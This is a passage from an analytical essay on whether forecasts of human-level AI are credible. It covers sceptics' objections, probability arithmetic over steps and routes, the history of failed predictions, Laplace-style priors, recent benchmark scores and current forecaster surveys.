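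Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) makes the same kind of objection to *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far surpass people. According to Grba, Bostrom describes how an already superintelligent program might take over the world but doesn't explain how it would become superintelligent, so the idea remains "a mere assumption". This is a little unfair, because Bostrom surveys several possible routes to superintelligence, including simulating a human brain. But listing routes doesn't show that any of them will succeed, so Grba can reasonably ask for more evidence.

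The complaint succeeds against anyone who argues only that nothing rules out human-level AI. Against other people, its strength depends on when it is made, because new evidence can change how plausible human-level AI is, though not whether it is logically possible. Floridi, writing in 2016, took Microsoft's chatbot Tay as typical of the state of AI and said it worked no better than kitchen paper because it absorbed whatever people sent it. The chatbots of 2025 and 2026 write working software and discuss technical subjects at length. Even Bender, who thinks they only manipulate the forms of words, grants that they can produce "plausible looking imitations of language use across many domains".

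None of this refutes Floridi if he meant machines with minds, like the film characters he lists. He said himself that machines seemed to be getting much better at human jobs. But anyone who applies his phrase "utterly implausible" to a forecast about performance needs evidence more recent than Tay. Floridi also calls the believers "Singularitarians" and the disbelievers "AItheists", treats each group as a church, and says both are mistaken.

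### Climbing a hill to reach the sky

A forecaster who has defined the terms and has some evidence may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, argued in 2012 that the field had repeatedly committed what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy, which is to treat a limited success as the first step on a path to machine intelligence. Someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. Dreyfus concluded that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible.

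Nordmann found a good example in the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute (about five letters) in 2006. According to the minutes, the devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

The forecast's arithmetic is worse than Nordmann says. If patients' speed had risen by the same amount every year, they would have reached about 173 bits a minute by 2020, or 22 letters, which is far slower than speech. If it had instead multiplied by 20 every four years, they would have reached 1.4 million bits a minute, or nearly 180,000 letters, which is far faster than speech. Both curves fit the two measurements equally well, and neither gives the answer recorded in the minutes.

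Nordmann's deeper objection, which more data points would not have answered, is that the curve measured the wrong thing. A spelling device detects an effort of concentration, and he denies that any existing trend leads from detecting that effort to transmitting a thought, which has meaning.

Some early successes do lead to the larger goal, however. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 covered 120 feet, and in 1919 two airmen flew 2,000 miles across the Atlantic without stopping. The short flight was a step towards the long one because engineers could cover the greater distance by improving what they already had, such as engines, fuel tanks and controls. A balloonist who goes higher every year is not on the way to the moon, because balloons need air. An early success is a step towards a goal only if the method that produced it can also deal with the obstacles that remain, and to judge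 that, somebody has to say what those obstacles are.

In AI, progress on an obstacle that critics named beforehand should count for more than progress on something researchers already did well. Bender mentions a famous pair of sentences by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one, the police deny some protestors a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated violence. To translate the pronoun into French, a translator has to decide whether it refers to the police or the protestors. Bender says that a program can approximate this by using patterns in text, but that doing it in general requires understanding the text and the social world. If a system handled many such sentences written after its training, that would be a stronger reason to expect general ability than another victory at chess.

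Bender would still object that good results on a finite set of test questions don't establish a general capability unless somebody has a theory of how the system gets them. That seems too demanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades, with good evidence that it relieved pain, before anyone worked out how. But without a theory they knew less about where it might fail, and her objection is strongest against forecasts that go far beyond anything researchers have tested.

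Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools of AI. One used logic and treated both minds and computers as devices for manipulating symbols, while the other used statistics and took its inspiration from the brain. Dreyfus directed his criticism at the first, which he thought had doomed itself by trying to capture human understanding in explicit rules. Today's language models come from the statistical school, so his criticism of rules doesn't automatically apply to them, though their makers can commit the first-step fallacy as easily as anyone else.

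Sceptics can also make the opposite mistake of inferring that a machine will always fail because it fails now. Papert (1968) made fun of Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* for arguing that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, a game robots have since learned to play.

### A slow forecast is still a forecast

People who want to dismiss forecasts altogether sometimes use Narayanan and Kapoor's work, but *AI as Normal Technology* itself forecasts that AI will transform the economy over decades. The main reason given is that before a new method affects most people's lives, researchers have to invent it, companies have to turn it into products, and users and institutions have to reorganize their work around it. When factories first adopted electricity, the large gains came only decades later, after owners had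 redesigned whole buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

In a May 2025 post, they also argued that AGI would not be a milestone, because no threshold of ability would bring sudden economic effects when crossed. In a guide to their position posted that September, they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

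Narayanan and Kapoor's slower forecast is open to the same complaints as the faster ones. It extrapolates from electricity and other past technologies, and it would be wrong if AI differed from them in the relevant way, perhaps by doing much of the reorganizing itself. Some of its terms are loose, since people could disagree about when an economy has been transformed. But Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for their forecast, and they accept that strong AGI within the next decade would count against it. A reader who prefers their view to the AI Futures Project's is choosing one forecast over another.

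The two are also partly about different things. Someone could expect machines to match people at most intellectual tasks by 2032 and still expect hospitals and courts not to make much use of them until the 2050s.

### Adding up steps and routes

People can also reach opposite verdicts from similar evidence because of how they divide up the question. Suppose a sceptic thinks that human-level AI by some date requires five things:

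- the supply of computing power keeps growing
- developers find enough training data
- systems learn to work reliably for weeks at a time
- investors keep paying
- governments don't stop the work

Suppose also that each has an 80% chance of happening and that they are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chances of the others. The chance that all five happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so the sceptic considers the outcome unlikely despite considering each step likely.

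An enthusiast might start from the ways developers could reach human-level AI: scaling up language models, simulating a brain, or using some method that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose each route has only a 20% chance of working, again independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the enthusiast can consider each route unlikely and still put the chance that at least one works at about 49%.

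Neither of them knows anything about AI that the other doesn't. Each could make the result more extreme by lengthening the list. Ten required steps at 80% each give about an 11% chance of success, and ten alternative routes at 20% each give about 89%. A reader should therefore check whether the sceptic has split one difficulty into several or listed requirements that can be avoided, and whether the enthusiast has counted the same route twice under different names.

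Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which is probably false in both. Success at one required step often makes the next more likely. A rush of investment, for example, would pay for both chips and data. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the total rises from 33% to about 65%. If we know only that each of the five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It would be zero if the steps interfered with each other so that at least one failed in every case, and 80% if they all succeeded or failed together.

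Routes can fail together too. Suppose all three depend on a discovery with a 50% chance of happening, and that once it happens each route has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops from 49% to about 39%. Having several paths does raise the probability of arriving by at least one of them, as Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*, but an extra path adds little if the same obstacle blocks them all.

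A forecaster can help most by giving the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and by stating what the different routes have in common. Otherwise the final percentage may depend more on how the forecaster lists the steps and routes than on the facts about AI.

### Who has to prove what

Bostrom and Nordmann disagreed about where the burden of proof lies. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He said that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of reversing the burden of proof. He compared the argument to that of creationists who argue that, because biologists cannot prove evolution with absolute certainty, schools should teach creationism as just another unproven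 theory. People who warned about global warming had to produce evidence, and Nordmann thinks that people who expect human-level AI should do the same.

He is right that not knowing whether something will happen is no reason to give it a 50% probability, or any other. But Bostrom's remark about 2050 doesn't depend on both outcomes being equally likely. Either someone will build human-level AI by 2050 or nobody will, so a person who gives the first outcome a 5% chance gives the second a 95% chance. "It will not happen soon" is a confident statement about the future, and it needs support as much as "it will happen soon" does. It may well have support, for example from the record of earlier forecasts.

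Pointing out that the other side lacks evidence is not enough to provide that support. Missing evidence counts against a claim only when we would probably have evidence if the claim were true. Seeing no elephant in a small kitchen is an excellent reason to think there isn't one if you are standing in the kitchen, but no reason at all if you are across the street and the curtains are drawn. A critic who bases a prediction on missing evidence therefore has to say what people would be seeing by now if human-level AI were ten years away, and then show that they aren't seeing it.

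Claims of impossibility need the most support. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, examines a book-length argument for impossibility, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They argue that engineers could produce human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software, that the brain is a complex system, and that no mathematical model can predict how such a system will behave. Rapaport replies that they have shown, at most, that no model using current kinds of mathematics can do so. They would need a proof to rule out every possible model, and they don't give one.

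He also questions whether an artificial mind would need a perfect model of anything. People manage without one, and a self-driving car that still has some serious accidents can be an improvement on human drivers if it has fewer than they do. Rapaport's objections leave open whether anyone will build human-level AI, and a forecast that gives a date would need much more support than that.

Each person has to support what they assert, whether they say human-level AI will arrive by 2035, won't arrive by 2035 or will never arrive. Only someone who says "I don't know" has nothing to prove, but they can't then plan as if it won't arrive.

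### Planning for what probably won't happen

An improbable forecast can still justify some preparation. Suppose a town has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do £50 million of damage. The average loss is £500,000 a year, so a wall that prevents the flood is worth building if it costs £200,000 a year. Opposing the wall because a flood next year is "speculative" would be a mistake, since the wall is meant to protect against an unlikely flood. Roache similarly points out that cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a highly unlikely outcome if the outcome is bad enough.

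The comparison is limited because the town has records of past floods, whereas human-level AI has never arrived, so the 1% has to come from judgement. The probability needs some grounds, even rough ones, because otherwise people could justify any expense by imagining a large enough disaster. The calculation should also include the attention that preparing takes up, which Nordmann points out is scarce. Brey (2012) warns that speculation about future technology has often been "way off the mark", and when it is, ethicists may spend years on the wrong problems.

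Waiting also has a disadvantage. Nordmann recommends patience as one way of doing ethics, and gives the toxicity of nanoparticles as an example of a real issue that emerged over time. De Pagter cites a difficulty with this approach that David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time people discover a technology's undesirable consequences, it is often so embedded in the economy and society that they can hardly control it. Work on measures that take years to put in place has to begin before anyone is sure they will be necessary.

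This favours precautions that are cheap and useful in many futures. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not expect superintelligence, recommend such policies under the name "resilience". For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious failures of their AI systems would be useful whether human-level AI arrived in five years or never.

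## What the record of AI forecasts shows

The record of AI forecasts is weaker evidence about the next 20 years than it seems, and would be even if every past forecast had failed. The most famous failures are also less clear-cut than retellings suggest. People who doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon usually point to this record, because researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s and have not delivered them on time.

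### Simon, Minsky and the first promises

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his claim that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon expected that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years late.

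Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the original sources of many early forecasts, dates it to 1960. The twenty years therefore ended in 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either date.

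Simon was discussing which jobs would go to machines, and he argued from comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best. People would keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, for example, and in services where customers want to deal with somebody face to face. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon was forecasting human-level AI. That seems a little generous to Simon, because comparative advantage would leave people with jobs even if machines did everything better. He could therefore have meant "any work" literally, in which case his forecast was wrong.

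The best-known forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, is more extreme and much less reliable. In the *Life* magazine article *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of starting to educate itself it would have "incalculable" powers. Darrach reported that many of Minsky's colleagues considered this timetable "somewhat wishful" and wanted 15 years.

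Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI that describe his written protest, and an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Other problems with the article support his denial. Darrach described watching a robot push a ramp across a room, roll up it and knock a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot, said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computers at the time. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

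Sceptics don't need the quotation, because Minsky made a similar mistake in his own writing. In 1967 he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good was also wrong. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

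But the boldest forecasters, such as Simon and Minsky, were not typical of their field. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, correctly chose more than 50 years.

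### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research and asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion. He called the resulting *Lighthill Report* (1973) a lay person's "highly personal view" after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, or getting machines to do particular jobs such as reading printed characters. Category C used computers to study the nervous systems of people and animals. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted mainly of building robots that imitated human abilities without replacing anyone at useful work. Lighthill saw respectable progress in A and C, though it had often fallen short of expectations, and he called progress in speech recognition and machine translation "very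 disappointing". He reported a widespread feeling that category B had done even worse and that nobody had given good reasons for pursuing it. This threatened the whole field, because he thought little else connected A and C.

According to the overview published with the Lighthill report, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy complained that Lighthill listed many authors he had consulted but cited no specific papers. McCarthy had helped found the field and was hardly neutral, but his complaint is fair if Lighthill wanted readers to check his judgements.

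Lighthill was assessing research, not predicting when machines would match people. His report is good evidence that the methods of 1973 were not delivering what their advocates had promised, and a funder who wanted results within ten years would have been right to heed it. But the report is poor evidence that the goals were out of reach. Speech recognition and machine translation, two of the areas that disappointed him, are now standard features of phones.

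The field also became more cautious. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. One configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that AI researchers have promised human-level machines continuously for 70 years.

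### Ninety-five dated predictions

Famous failures are a biased sample because people remember the most embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a larger collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Forecasters gave their dates in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and if someone named a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. If a prediction combined several experts' opinions, he used the median expert's date, so a survey of 67 people would count no more than one person's prediction. Some forecasters predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligence, and Armstrong used their dates without adjusting them.

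Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years, even after leaving out dates beyond 2100. The one clear pattern was a tendency to put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala classified, 21 of the 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%) fell in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

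That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and had treated everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and, apparently, non-experts who relied on what experts told them. The supposed experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

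AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, another version of Grace's post, includes a new analysis by Armstrong of forecasts by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were more than 75 years ahead. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but he still saw a tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except the last.

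Occupation seems to matter, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it rather than because some occupations provide better information. Armstrong et al., citing the 1972 survey, suggest that people who publish predictions may also differ from their colleagues. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection of 95 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The forecasts are therefore far from 95 independent judgements of the evidence.

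Psychological research also gives good reason to expect genuine experts to forecast AI badly. Armstrong and colleagues cite findings that experts judge best when they get quick feedback on repeated, predictable tasks. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts the first human-level AI may wait decades for a single result.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, shows how hard it is to tell which forecasts to trust. The conference's organisers included McCarthy, Minsky and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this should have seemed much more reliable than the criticisms Dreyfus began publishing in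 1965, since Dreyfus had no apparent background in AI. Yet he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and the organisers badly underestimated how hard their problems were. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet accomplished any of the tasks in the proposal. Machines can now use language, at least, so the organisers misjudged how long the work would take rather than what machines could do.

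The spread and the cluster are evidence of different failings. If forecasts differ by a century, many of them must be wrong, but AI Impacts points out that the whole distribution could still be informative. The cluster is more worrying. If forecasters were following evidence of an approaching event, the wait they predict should generally shrink as the event gets closer. Forecasters have predicted a wait of about 20 years in every decade, which suggests that many of them are instead choosing a date that is comfortably far away. This doesn't show that human-level AI is more than 20 years away, because forecasters' habits don't affect when it will arrive.

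### What 70 years of failure are worth

Until something happens for the first time, every forecast that it would have happened by now is wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and everyone who had expected an earlier proof was wrong. We would see an unbroken record of failed forecasts whether human-level AI were impossible or two years away.

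Failure is still some evidence, and a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the chance is the same every day but unknown, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

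To apply the rule to AI, replace each sunrise with a year in which nobody builds human-level AI. Counting from the Dartmouth conference in 1956, there have been 70 such years, so the chance that the next year also passes without success is 71/72. If it does, the chance for the year after is 72/73, and so on. The chance of 20 more years without success is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91,

because every number between the first and the last cancels. That is about 78%, which leaves about a 22% chance that somebody succeeds within 20 years.

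No one should adopt this 22% as a forecast as it stands. The calculation assumes that a year of research in 1960 had the same chance of success as a year now, although far more people work on AI today and have far more powerful computers. It also leaves out everything researchers have learned except that they haven't yet succeeded. Its starting point is also very strange, because with no failures to count, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1956 it would have put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 95%.

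Davidson (2021) tried to correct the calculation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He thought this was too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year, so he replaced that figure with one based on comparable projects, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. For these, he thought the first-year chance should be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

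Davidson's preferred version then works much as Laplace's rule does. If the chance in the first year is 1 in X, then after n years of failure the chance in the following year is 1 in X + n. Applied to 1956 and 2026, this gives the following results:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of success within 20 years, as of 1956 | Chance of success within 20 years, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
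| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 95% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

Seventy years of failure should greatly reduce the confidence of someone who expected quick success, as Simon did. It makes almost no difference to someone who always expected the work to take centuries, because that person never expected success this early. Davidson concludes that failure so far is not strong evidence for a low probability of AGI by 2036. Within his framework, anyone who puts that probability below about 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. A sceptic may have good reasons for that belief, but they would have to come from something other than the failed forecasts.

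The results also depend on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in researchers' total work, and 15% when he counted growth in the computing power used to develop AI systems. Research and computing power were both growing quickly, so the coming years would contain more attempts than the same number of earlier years. After combining these approaches and setting aside some probability for AGI being impossible, he estimated about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

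Davidson admits that the choice of comparable projects is highly subjective. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that giving it a probability is useless. Davidson answers that the model doesn't require research to be a literal series of attempts, because it can be read as a spread of guesses about how much total effort AGI will take. This answers the objection about trials, but the model still depends on someone's guesses.

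The model also leaves out most of what people know. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only an annual report on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. People who have used a computer since then have more evidence than that, and he intended his figures as a starting point for them to revise.

### Scores that rose faster than expected

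Tests of AI systems are one source of better evidence, and since 2025 the results of several have counted against sceptics. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. The system is placed in small game-like environments without instructions. It has to find out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with human players. People can solve all of the environments.

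The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as revised that April, reported a top score of 0.50% on its test of learning unfamiliar tasks, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported 30.16% for Opus 5, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported 62.7% for Astra. Anyone who took the first results, published in March, to show that such systems cannot learn unfamiliar tasks had to abandon that view within six months.

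Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The second harness used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage long stretches of information. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. The difference suggests that no single score should be read as a measure of the model alone.

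FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures something closer to expert work. Its problems are original mathematics with answers a computer can check, and those in Tier 4 challenge professional researchers. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best systems.

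The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems may therefore have caused some of the early failures. They are unlikely to account for most of the rise from 5% to nearly 100%, but they make the exact size of the improvement uncertain.

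Newer mathematical results go beyond problems with known answers. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, October 2026) presents 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

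The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) compares its panel's expectations with recent benchmark results, which suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is the opposite of Simon's error, and it undermines any general rule that AI experts are too optimistic.

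Observers outside the field made similar mistakes. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls people he knew who staked much of their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He thought this was "a pretty bad bet", and now writes that it succeeded more than he could have imagined. His examples include a co-founder of Anthropic, so they are partly a selection of people whose bets succeeded. Still, he is right that dismissing them was a mistake, which the failures of the 1960s would have encouraged him to make.

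### What the tests leave out

OpenAI says that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The foundation is right to be cautious. A system that does very badly on a test people find easy must lack some human ability, but doing very well shows only that it has the abilities the test requires. Being good at learning small games, for example, is not enough to show that a system could run a hospital.

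FrontierMath has a similar limit. People choose each problem in advance and make sure it has a definite answer, so Tier 4 barely tests how well an AI can choose problems or decide when to abandon them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, which would have been remarkable a few years earlier, but the papers' original authors judged the two results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

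Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, and both models came before Astra. The authors also knew how they had answered the questions themselves, which could have made them judge the agents' answers more harshly. Still, the study deserves more weight than its size suggests as evidence about human-level AI, because it tests a part of intellectual work that ordinary benchmarks omit. It also somewhat supports the suspicion that machines will do worst at work that calls for initiative. That suspicion would be much better supported if newer agents failed in the same way across 50 projects.

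*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a 2026 opinion piece in Live Science, accepts that current systems are impressively good at writing, coding and mathematics, but argues that they still fail to reason consistently, plan for the long term or perform reliably outside their training data. Its author expects advanced AI to prove too expensive and not useful enough, and thinks funding could collapse as it did in the 1970s.

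The complaint about unfamiliar tasks is harder to maintain after ARC-AGI-3, though a small game is still much simpler than an unfamiliar job. The complaint about cost doesn't depend on any benchmark, because a system could match people at most intellectual tasks and still be too expensive to use widely. By Davidson's definition, such a system would not count as AGI. But "the great disappointment", as the author calls it, is also a forecast, and he gives no date or probability by which to score it.

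### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts define human-level AI differently, so their dates are hard to compare. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has two popular questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass several tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" must also pass a much harder conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

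Both dates are later than those on the site in early 2025, even though systems have improved enormously since then. A sceptic could reasonably take this as a sign that forecasters had been too excited, though the forecasters need not consider recent progress disappointing. A forecast date should move later whenever a year brings less progress than people expected, even if it brings a lot. The second question also requires a robot, so slow progress with mechanical hands could delay its date without affecting the desk work of lawyers or chemists.

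*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports later forecasts for AGI, with a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events). Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that people who quote the date often leave out. In a separate question, the experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists by 2100. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, their overall chance for 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their overall 50% date would be some years later. This is only a rough guide to the panel, because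 the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

The institute considers these same experts' expectations too low, which is a reason, though not a very strong one, to suspect that 2050 is too late. Someone can underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still be right about how long it takes to go from high scores to outperforming nearly everyone in every office job.

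A 40% chance of human-level AI by 2050 is well above what the history of failure alone implies. Laplace's rule, applied to the failed years since 1956, gives a chance of about 25% by 2050. Davidson's version, which starts from a chance of 1 in 300, gives about 6%. Experts who give a higher figure must be relying on what they know about AI systems and the effort going into them. A sceptic who thinks their figure is too high has to dispute that evidence, and citing Simon's forecast does not do so.

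## Whether the forecasts are wishful thinking

Some sceptics suggest that people expect human-level AI because they want it, or because they make money when others expect it. These are two different accusations, and neither disputes the evidence for the forecasts. Each probably fits some forecasters, but neither shows that a forecast is wrong.

### What the charge requires

The Skeptic's Dictionary defines wishful thinking as interpreting facts "according to what one would like to be the case" instead of according to the evidence. Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding hope for a dry day. If the weather service gives a 90% chance of dry weather and they expect it to be dry, they believe what they want to believe, but the forecast explains their confidence. If it gives a 30% chance and they still feel sure, although they would have told any other couple to hire a marquee, they are thinking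 wishfully.

To show that a forecaster is thinking wishfully, a critic has to show that the forecaster wants human-level AI, that this wish causes the belief that it is coming, and that the forecaster's evidence is too weak to explain the belief. The wish is usually the easiest of these to establish, but on its own it is weak evidence of wishful thinking.

A wishful belief can turn out to be true. A couple who expect a dry day because they want one may still get it. By contrast, the minimal description of self-deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) includes a false belief.

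However, people typically reach the conclusion they want only when they can justify it to themselves, for example by ignoring some of the evidence or explaining it away. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) draws on psychological research to make this point in discussing users and developers who believe that chatbots are conscious, perhaps because the belief is comforting or helps to attract investors. The conclusion people want is easier to justify when the evidence is mixed and nobody will soon find out who was right. Both are true of forecasts of human-level AI, whether people dread it or long for it.

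Commercial hype differs from wishful thinking because the speaker may not believe it. An executive who tells investors that AGI is three years away while privately expecting it to take thirty is misleading them. His private emails might expose him, but a wishful thinker would write the same thing in private as he says in public, so a critic would have to examine his reasoning.

### Forecasters and their own deaths

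One accusation of wishful thinking is specific enough to test. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date the predictor could live to see.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* repeats Kelly's account of where the idea came from. Maes collected public predictions that people would one day upload their minds into computers, and compared the predicted dates with the year each predictor would turn seventy. The years matched in every case, though according to Kelly nobody kept the data. Someone who hopes uploading will save them from death would want it to arrive by the time they turn seventy.

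Armstrong and Sotala looked for the same pattern in their collection of dated AI predictions. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, they calculated the gap between the predicted date and the predictor's expected death. A gap of zero would fit the law perfectly. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. If the gaps had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year window, so 22% shows little clustering.

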